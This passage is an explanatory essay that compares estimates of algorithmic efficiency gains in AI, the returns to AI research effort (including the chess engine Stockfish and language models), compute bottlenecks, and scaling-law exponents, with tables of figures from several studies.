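The simplest way to measure this improvement is to fix a level of performance and record how little compute later models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition, using the accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, as the target. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), developers could match AlexNet by 2019 with 1/44 of the compute. That is about 5.5 doublings of efficiency in seven years, or one every 15 to 16 months.

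This kind of record is based on a handful of models, so it is very noisy. Ho's essay mentions cases where the same method gave rates as high as 30,000-fold a year. In a later study of image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated a doubling time of nine months, but Tadepalli gives the 95% confidence interval as 4 to 25 months. The older result is well within that interval.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point for language models. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fits a statistical model that relates each one's performance to its compute and release date. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell 2.7-fold a year (interval 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), which many authors round to threefold.

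The study assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given date, which is clearly false. If the laboratories with the most chips also have the best methods, some of the benefit of those methods will be attributed to the chips, and algorithmic progress will look slower than it was. Other patterns in the data could make the estimate too high. Whitfill (2025) argued that the bias could be large in either direction. Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, concedes in his essay that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower than the study reported.

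### Combining many benchmarks

Most benchmarks stop being informative within a year or two because models master them, so none gives a long record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units. On the paper's scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

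They then split each model's score into a part due to compute and a part due to everything else:

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is the gain in capability when training compute grows by a factor of *e*, and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Find a family of models that a developer trained with the same methods at several sizes. Since only the compute differs, the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute gives *k*.
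2. Average *k* over the families with enough data, which gives 0.168.
3. Use this *k* to calculate *b* for the other models. Among the most capable models at each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year.
4. Convert the rise in *b* into compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The estimate of *k* is the weak point because Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each.

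| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2- to 10-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1- to 10-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7- to 50-fold |

A lower *k* means extra compute achieves less, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The effect is large because *k* is in the exponent. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out, so their full range runs from no progress to a 50-fold improvement a year.

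The choice of models also affects the estimate. A model can be among the most capable simply because its developer spent more on compute. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest *b* instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold a year. The higher figure is arguably closer to what researchers achieved, since it follows the best methods in use rather than the largest budgets.

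### Counting the later stages of training

These estimates mostly describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then train the model further in a stage called post-training, for example on problems with answers that a program can check. Post-training produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models need far more compute each time someone uses them.

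The rate for the whole process should therefore be higher than the rate for pretraining alone. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate of 3.5-fold a year for all stages, from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's work on time horizons. Ho's best guess in the 2026 essay is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, though he admits that his answer might vary from day to day.

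An improvement of tenfold a year is hard to reconcile with how little some models differ. At that rate, algorithms would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3 has a more modern design, but Ho doubts that its algorithms alone could explain so large a factor. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, and the difference implies progress of two- to fivefold a year.

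Published estimates of algorithmic progress have risen from about 1.7-fold a year in 2020 to tenfold in 2026. The later estimates cover different tasks and more stages of training, so the rise isn't evidence that algorithms are improving faster. Some of the measured progress may also come from developers training models to do well on the benchmarks. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the high figures, since the models also improve on other tasks.

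### Catching up with a known result

Matching an existing model with less compute is easier than reaching its level for the first time. A later developer knows the result is possible, may be able to read how others achieved it, and doesn't have to repeat their failed experiments.

The follower can also learn from the leader's model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and took about 3% as much compute to train. Counting only DistilBERT's own training, efficiency rose more than thirty-fold. But if BERT took 100 units of compute, a developer starting from nothing would need 103 units to train both.

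This helps explain why estimates of catch-up progress are so high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, has put it at 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, the compute needed to match an existing model would halve every two to three months. A competitor could then reproduce a leading model soon after its release, but the leading laboratory wouldn't find its next model 16 times cheaper to develop, because it has no better model to copy.

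Forecasts of frontier progress should therefore not use catch-up rates. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by dropping distilled models from their data, but models trained partly on other models' outputs can be hard to identify. Catch-up gains still have some effect on the frontier, because a laboratory that can make a cheaper copy of its own best model can run more copies as research assistants.

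### Taking improvements out one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to add up the contributions of known improvements, rather than infer progress from whatever compute doesn't explain. They ran ablation experiments, in which they trained a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error.

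| Modern component | Older alternative | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block of the network | Normalisation after each block | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a method for adjusting the model's weights | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer schedule for the size of training steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

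None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than the separate figures suggest. Multiplying the individual gains from four changes made since 2017 gives a 3.55-fold improvement, but a model with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with the newer components. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might work worse than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

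They also found that the modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this small scale. Most language models used LSTMs before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The total comes to about 76-fold after adding other researchers' estimates of the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and models that use only part of their network for each word. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for roughly the same period, almost 300 times as much.

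### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and compared how quickly each improved. After subtracting the error that even the best possible model would make, they found that ten times more compute reduces an LSTM's error by about 14% and a Transformer's by about 19%. The Transformer's advantage therefore widens as models grow.

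The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage is about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute that developers used for notable models in 2017. It is 352-fold when extrapolated to 2023, even if developers split their compute between model size and data as they usually did before 2022.

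Correcting that division was worth another 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023. It also matters more for larger models, because the old rule made developers train models that were increasingly too big for their data. All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted, whose benefit doesn't depend on scale, add only 2.6-fold. The total is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

or 3,360-fold before rounding. Measured in logarithms, two changes account for 88% of the progress between 2012 and 2023.

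The 3,360-fold total over eleven years works out to 2.1-fold a year, while the 76-fold total for small models is only 1.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the work as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Accounts of the research differ on the frontier figure. Tadepalli, for example, quotes a total of 6,930-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

All the frontier figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, which used at most about 10^18 arithmetic operations, compared with about 10^22 for the 2023 models. If the difference between the two slopes were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The yearly rate would vary much less, from 1.8- to 2.6-fold, but these ranges cover only one source of error. Researchers have also put much more work into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might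 narrow the gap.

If the result is roughly right, much of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from applying an old discovery to larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same methods, so none of them reflects a new discovery. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as a plain Transformer of the same size, so the growth rate by that measure is zero.

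This complicates the growth equation, which treats algorithmic efficiency as the result of research effort. If a laboratory's training budget stopped growing, its researchers could keep finding improvements as fast as before, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would stop widening, and measured algorithmic progress would slow. An economist who ignored compute would wrongly conclude that ideas had become harder to find.

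Ho finds the case for scale plausible but doesn't think scale explains everything. For instance, AI capabilities improved a lot in the year before his essay, even though training compute grew little. He thinks better data is a more likely cause.

### Better data or better algorithms

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most so-called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages, but they now select and rewrite their training text, generate more of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. They also pay heavily for it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, according to Ho.

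Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they collected a publicly known recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on every combination of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one improved it 3.7-fold.

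When Patel and Han updated both the recipe and the text, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the two gains had multiplied, the total would have been 44-fold. Patel and Han still regard the gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the text accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. But the shortfall suggests that separate estimates for data and algorithms can't safely be multiplied together.

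Their largest models used 10^19 operations, far below the frontier, and the balance might be different at larger scales. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text. A large model can learn from almost any useful text, and selecting too strictly would mean training it on the same text many times. Patel and Han also point out that many improvements to model design were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible. Tests on small models capture almost none of that value.

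The distinction matters for diminishing returns because filtering draws on a limited supply of data. Most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and once developers have found the best pages, further filtering can achieve little. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post based on Millidge's argument, predicts that progress will slow when developers run out of data between 2028 and 2031. Its author later admitted misreading a paper's results on how much progress came from data. The prediction also depends on how well AI-written text can replace human text, which Patel and Han didn't test.

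If data explains a large part of the progress, money spent on data should also count as research effort. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. An estimate that includes the gains from better data but leaves out its cost will overstate the return to research.

### Dividing progress by effort

The estimates differ in what they measure, so averaging them would not give a true rate.

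| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Known improvements, 2012–2023 | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier models | Known improvements, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
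| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

The evidence suggests that AI algorithms have improved several-fold a year at the frontier, and probably much less for anyone who trains only small models, but it doesn't support a precise figure.

It also gives little evidence of whether the rate has been steady. For example, the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, but the gains could have been large early on and small later. A dated series of improvements is a better test. In the public NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible, and the organisers log each new record.

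Even in such a contest, the time saved is a misleading measure. Cutting a run from 40 minutes to 20 saves ten times as much time as cutting it from four minutes to two, but both double the speed. The minutes saved can therefore shrink while progress remains steadily exponential. To detect diminishing returns, one would have to check whether each halving takes more time, people or experiments than the last. A contest with small models would also not show any gains that appear only at large scale.

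For AI research as a whole, too, steady progress doesn't rule out diminishing returns, because research effort has also been growing. The rate of progress has to be divided by the growth rate of effort, which Ho and Whitfill put at 1.15. Efficiency gains of 2.1-fold a year then imply a return to research of about 0.6, and gains of sixfold a year imply about 1.6. These returns fall on opposite sides of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Both are rough, since the efficiency figures cover different years from the effort figure.

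## Estimates of the return to research in software and AI

An estimate of *r* is more trustworthy when the figures for efficiency and effort come from the same field and the same years. Besiroglu's 2020 thesis, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, studied the return to research in machine learning. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gave estimates of *r* for a chess engine, four other kinds of software and the American economy. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) added one for language models.

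Two reports from Forethought, a research organisation, also give estimates. Eth and Davidson combined evidence from several fields in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson and Houlden built on that work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Some of the figures below come from a comparison by Tadepalli.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
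|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| US economy | Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | Not given |
| Chess engine | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden, Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
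| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| AI software in general | Eth and Davidson, Forethought | None | 1–4 |

The chess range is a 95% interval, most of the others are 90% intervals, and Eth and Davidson's is a best guess. Despite these differences, every central estimate for software is well above those for the American economy. One doubling of research effort has come with about one or two doublings of efficiency in most kinds of software, but only a quarter to a third of a doubling in national productivity.

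### When a return of 1 matters

As long as people do all the research, *r* = 1 has no special significance. If effort doubles every year, then under balanced growth efficiency doubles every 15 months at *r* = 0.8 and every 10 months at *r* = 1.2. If the growth rate of effort then halves, both doubling times eventually double, to 30 and 20 months.

The threshold matters once AI systems do the research, because better software then means more researchers. Forethought illustrates this with a single AI system that writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 1.5 months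 and the third just over one, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the return to research is ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 in the first and ln 2 / ln 1.5 = 1.71 in the second.

Even then, the threshold applies only to how efficiently a computer can do research when it runs a finished system. The chess figure and Tadepalli's own estimate of 1.07 for AI measure this kind of efficiency. But the computer vision estimates concern the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much practice a system needs to learn by trial and error. As Epoch AI points out, an *r* above 1 in those fields is not exactly the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

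### Two growth rates or a full record

The naive method, as Erdil and colleagues call it, divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. They show that it works fairly well even outside balanced growth if effort rises continually and λ is high.

The alternative is to fit the growth equation to a dated record of research effort and software efficiency. The equation has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), so this takes at least four measurements of efficiency, and many more if progress is noisy. A full record is valuable because it can show whether progress speeds up when effort jumps, which is evidence about λ, and whether it slows while effort stays level, which is evidence about β. Few kinds of software have a good enough record.

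### The chess engine

Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers have improved for over a decade, has the best record. Its developers estimate how many Elo points, the units of chess ratings, each new version gains. They have also measured how many points Stockfish gains when it simply has more computing time. Erdil and colleagues used the second relationship to convert rating gains into efficiency:

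efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 143)

A version that is 100 points stronger is therefore about twice as efficient, since the old version would need twice the computing time to play as well. A version that is 200 points stronger is about four times as efficient.

They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared platform where developers test proposed changes. From 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, they estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives *r* = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is just over one standard error below 1, so the true value could be above 1. At that β, the doubling time would lengthen by about four months for every year that effort stayed constant.

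The naive method divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.55 a year, by that of testing, 0.23, and gives 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of *r* = 0.83. The fitted parameters suggest that the naive estimate is higher because Stockfish was improving much faster than the growth in testing could sustain. With *r* = 0.83, growth of 0.23 in effort can sustain growth of only 0.19 in efficiency. Progress should therefore have been slowing, but the adjustment is very gradual when λ is low. By the formula for how quickly doubling times adjust, half of the adjustment takes ln 2 / (0.39 × 0.23), or nearly eight years.

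If the fit is right, Stockfish's doubling time would lengthen from its average of 15 months towards 44 months, even if testing kept growing at 23% a year. A forecaster who relied on the naive ratio would expect it to stay at 15 months.

The result depends heavily on one event in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions and the program's efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues chose a statistical model that allows for sudden jumps, but one jump in a decade is little evidence of how often to expect them. The neural-network research behind the jump also took place mostly outside Stockfish, so the count of tests leaves out much of the effort.

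There is some evidence that the tests contribute to progress. If they had no influence, a result this strong would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to the first 80% of the record, it predicted the rest slightly better than an equation that ignored effort. But developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the tests partly follow progress instead of causing it. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

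### Fields with a single growth figure

For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the researchers who wrote relevant papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. One growth figure can't determine three unknowns, so they began with a wide range of possible values and used the figure to narrow it. The initial 90% range for *r* was 0.03 to 37. For computer vision, a single observation narrowed it to between 0.82 and 2.42.

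Much of that large reduction comes from the assumptions. Erdil and colleagues report that their starting assumption about the normal pace of progress considerably affected the results. With one observation, they also couldn't test whether the growth equation describes these fields. Epoch AI therefore gives the chess estimate more weight than the other four, although those four all have medians above 1.

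The highest estimate, an *r* of 3.54, is for SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. It perhaps has the weakest basis, because it assumes that the solvers' efficiency doubled every two years from 1997 to 2018. Erdil and colleagues inferred that rate from Moore's law and a statement that algorithms had improved these programs at least as much as hardware had. The estimate's interval lies entirely above 1, but it doesn't account for uncertainty in the two-year figure.

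A field can have a high *r* even if its progress is slow. Efficiency in linear programming, a method for problems such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, doubled only every 6.3 years, while efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months. Yet the naive estimates of *r* are almost the same, at 1.51 for linear programming and 1.45 for computer vision. These estimates imply that the number of authors grew by about 7% or 8% a year in linear programming but nearly doubled every year in computer vision.

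Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to language models, counting papers instead of authors. Of the estimates for fields of AI, only theirs has an interval that excludes 1, but it too relies on a single average growth rate.

### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought starts from these estimates and adds one for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States both grew by roughly 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of 4, an estimate Forethought advises readers to treat with great caution.

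The report then adjusts its estimate of *r* upwards, because measures of training efficiency leave out later improvements to a trained model and the value of new abilities. It suggests that each omission could mean the true *r* is up to twice as high. This is possible, but growth rates add, so *r* would double only if the missing improvements compounded every year as fast as the measured ones. A single technique that makes models five times as efficient raises efficiency once and has no lasting effect on its growth rate.

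These estimates also have a selection problem, since researchers estimate *r* for fields such as chess and computer vision partly because those fields have progress to measure. Close to half of the algorithm families in Forethought's source hardly improved on large problems, and their *r* would be near zero if anyone had kept working on them. This selection matters less for language models, which are of interest in their own right, but it makes the other fields a poor guide to what happens when AI research moves to a new approach.

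### Authors as a measure of effort

Counting authors can overstate the growth of research effort in a young field. The computer vision count includes only papers that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning, the use of large neural networks. If a field has a constant 1,000 researchers and the number who use deep learning rises from 10 to 640 in six years, the count of deep learning authors doubles every year even though the field hasn't grown. If efficiency doubles every nine months, this count gives an *r* of 1.3. Counting everyone in the field would show no growth in effort and so give a far higher *r*.

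Ideas also move between fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network. Language models use them, but the idea owes much to work in computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it. Ho and Whitfill think including academic research, which has grown more slowly, would probably raise *r*, though ideas from outside the companies may be less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the largest scale.

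Other errors have the opposite effect. A company that stops publishing drops out of the count even as it hires thousands of people. Author counts then understate the growth in effort, so the estimate of *r* is too high. None of these counts includes the computing power the researchers used.

### How experimental compute changes the estimate

Ho and Whitfill's second method shows how much compute matters. It uses their growth rate of 1.15 a year for research effort, which comes from OpenAI's staff and compute spending since the release of ChatGPT, with about two thirds of the weight on compute. They assumed that software efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, or threefold, which gives

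*r* = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

If staff is the only input, growing at 0.85 a year, the same progress gives *r* = 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29. Including compute as an input lowers *r* to just below 1.

The exact weight makes little difference to *r*. Ho and Whitfill's lowest estimate of the compute share, 59%, comes from $1 billion spent on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. Their highest, about 75%, counts only research staff but includes staff equity and a wider range of research costs. Across this range, *r* varies only from 0.99 to 0.93.

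Leaving compute out matters more for forecasts in which only one of the two inputs slows. The table shows what the doubling time of efficiency would eventually be.

| Change in inputs | Forecast with staff as the only input | Forecast with staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep growing as before | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| Hiring stops, compute keeps growing | Lengthens without limit | 10 months |
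| Compute stops growing, hiring continues | 7.6 months | 31 months |

Both versions fit the past equally well, but the one that leaves out compute greatly overestimates the effect of a hiring freeze and completely misses the effect of a chip shortage.

The omission also affects the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If AI systems do all the work of research staff but the stock of chips is fixed, only the third of effort that comes from labour can grow. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide every estimate of *r* by three. Their figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the very top of its range stays above 1. Forethought makes a smaller cut for the same reason, lowering its range from 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2.

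The threefold cut may be too large or too small, depending on how easily extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Ho and Whitfill assume that 1% more labour always adds the same percentage to effort, however scarce chips become. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, found that research equipment and research staff across the American economy replace each other less easily than this assumption implies. If AI is similar, even a huge number of AI researchers would add little without more chips, and the threefold cut would be too small.

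The evidence from AI companies is contradictory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one version of their analysis, labour and compute are good substitutes. In a second version, which assumes that useful experiments must be near the scale of the largest models, each is nearly useless without the other. Whether labour can substitute for compute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

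Forethought argues that historical estimates of *r* predict future returns well. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute that every experiment needs. But Forethought also acknowledges that past growth in compute may have kept research easy. Each time developers could train much larger models, they could look for methods that work only at the new size, and the first such methods were probably easy to find. With a fixed stock of chips, that supply of easy discoveries would stop, and *r* would be lower than any historical estimate.

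### Whether growth had settled

Ho and Whitfill's second method also assumes balanced growth, and its data cover only about three years. If λ is 1, the adjustment to a new growth rate of effort is half complete after about seven months, so three years is long enough. If λ is as low as in the chess data, reaching that point takes a year and a half. AI companies expanded very rapidly after ChatGPT came out, so efficiency may not have fully adjusted yet, in which case the true *r* is above 0.96.

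This bias is the opposite of the one in the Stockfish data, where progress was faster than effort could sustain. The direction of the error therefore varies by field, and correcting it requires knowing λ.

Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software efficiency grew at a constant rate, and they consider the evidence for this weak. Reasoning models might have accelerated the growth. Ho has since written for Epoch AI that some analyses of this kind used overly conservative estimates. His later guess of tenfold progress a year would raise *r* in the example from 0.96 to 2.0, a far larger change than any plausible adjustment to the compute share would cause.

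### Difficulty and duplication

Steady growth can be used to estimate *r* but not λ and β separately, and the American economy is an extreme case of steady growth. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between Bloom and colleagues' measures of research effort and productivity, so 67 years of data provide only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They estimate β at 5.4, with a standard error of 2.5.

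They couldn't even rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that this measure of research effort doesn't affect productivity. They conclude that the data alone do not particularly support the idea that more researchers have driven American productivity growth, and that critics of Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort have a stronger case than before. But three effective observations would rarely be enough to detect a real effect. Anyone who accepts on other grounds that research raises productivity can still use the estimate of about 0.25 for *r*, which is much more precise than those for λ and β.

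The same problem affects AI, where effort and efficiency have both grown steadily. For computer vision, the 90% interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05. If research effort stopped growing, the doubling time would lengthen each year by two months at the low end of this interval and by almost three years at the high end. The data on *r*, the subject of most of the debate, narrow this range very little.

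The estimates of λ are also hard to believe. The medians for all four fields with a single growth figure are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such values are unrealistic but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either estimate alone.

A deeper difficulty is that progress also attracts effort. AI companies hire people and buy chips partly because their models are improving, so effort and progress would rise together even if the extra effort achieved little. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to separate cause from effect. A laboratory could, for example, randomly assign researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and compare their progress. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. Only a few companies could run the second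 test in full, because it would take as much compute as training a leading model.

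## What each further unit of compute buys

Better algorithms and more chips both raise effective compute, which developers want only because it makes their models more capable. Whether each doubling of effective compute adds less capability than the last depends partly on the evidence and partly on how one measures capability.

### Scaling laws and their small exponents

The measure with the longest record is loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss can't fall to zero, because even a perfect model couldn't guess every word. The part above this floor, the excess loss, falls as developers use more training compute, *C*. A scaling law describes the relationship:

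loss = E + K · C^(−κ)

Here E is the floor, K is a constant, and κ (kappa) determines how much extra compute helps. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, shows where κ comes from. Compute pays for both a larger model and more training text. If loss falls with exponent *a* in the size of the model and *b* in the amount of text, then

κ = ab / (a + b)

With both exponents at 0.126, κ is only 0.063, because the developer has to split the extra compute between the two inputs. At that value, which Lu uses as an illustration, halving the excess loss takes about 60,000 times the compute (2^(1/0.063)).

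Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, gives an exponent of about 0.05 in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), which raises the compute multiplier needed for each halving to a million. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that developers had already achieved one halving, that the next would take another million times as much compute, and that the one after that was probably out of reach.

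| Exponent κ | Fall in excess loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000-fold |
| 0.063 | 14% | 60,000-fold |
| 0.09 | 19% | 2,000-fold |

The last row is based on the small Transformers that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained to study algorithmic progress. The estimates may differ partly because they treat the floor differently. Returns are poor at all three exponents, but the difference between a thousandfold and a millionfold increase is too large to put much weight on any single figure.

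In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord argues that the usual graphs hide the diminishing returns to compute. OpenAI's graphs from 2020 use logarithmic scales on both axes, so loss falls in a straight line even though each equal step to the right multiplies the compute.

Lu accepts the arithmetic and concludes that efficiency has to keep doubling. Suppose a developer starts with one year's worth of compute and uses the same amount of electricity every year. If efficiency never improves, ten more years cut the excess loss by 14%. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, the same ten years cut it by 31%.

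### The same progress on different scales

Returns look steady on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 15 points for each factor of ten. The table compares this with excess loss, using κ = 0.063.

| Training compute | Excess loss | Fall since the previous row | ECI points gained | Gain since the previous row |
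|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | 0 | – |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 30 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 45 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 60 | 15 |

If the straight line continued that far, the 60,000-fold increase in compute that halves excess loss would add over 70 ECI points, more than four times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. An increase that only halves excess loss would therefore look like several generations of progress on the index.

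Other scales make returns look even better, though the AI models are the same. Cunningham and colleagues define capability in their model as *e* raised to the power of the ECI score, so each doubling of compute multiplies capability about 90-fold. Their test for self-sustaining acceleration gives the same answer on either scale, because it measures how much capability adds to research, and the choice of units cancels out.

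The choice of scale affects how much a result seems to be worth, but not how fast the compute needed to reach it grows. Each further 15 ECI points takes ten times as much compute as the 15 before, so the gain from one extra chip shrinks steeply on the index too. The index rises steadily over time only because developers keep multiplying their effective compute.

The straight line has held across many orders of magnitude of compute. But outsiders have only uncertain estimates of the compute used to train models released since 2024, so they could have missed a recent bend. The slope was also measured against training compute. If better algorithms help large models more than small ones, a tenfold gain in efficiency may not add the same 15 points as a tenfold increase in compute.

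### A test with a ceiling

Because MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, steady progress can look like a slowdown. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that if AI were improving itself, each gain should take less effort than the last, but yearly gains on the test shrank from 16.1 points to 3.6 as spending rose.

One way to allow for the ceiling is to use odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. In this invented example, a model starts with one right answer for each wrong one, and its odds double every year.

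| Year | Right answers per wrong answer | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 1 | 2 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 80.0% | 13.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 94.1% | 5.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 97.0% | 2.9 |

The yearly gain falls from 16.7 points to 2.9, much like the fall in the paper, even though the odds double every year. So the MMLU figures are what one would expect from steady progress, but they don't prove it, because a test that models have nearly mastered is a poor measure of further progress.

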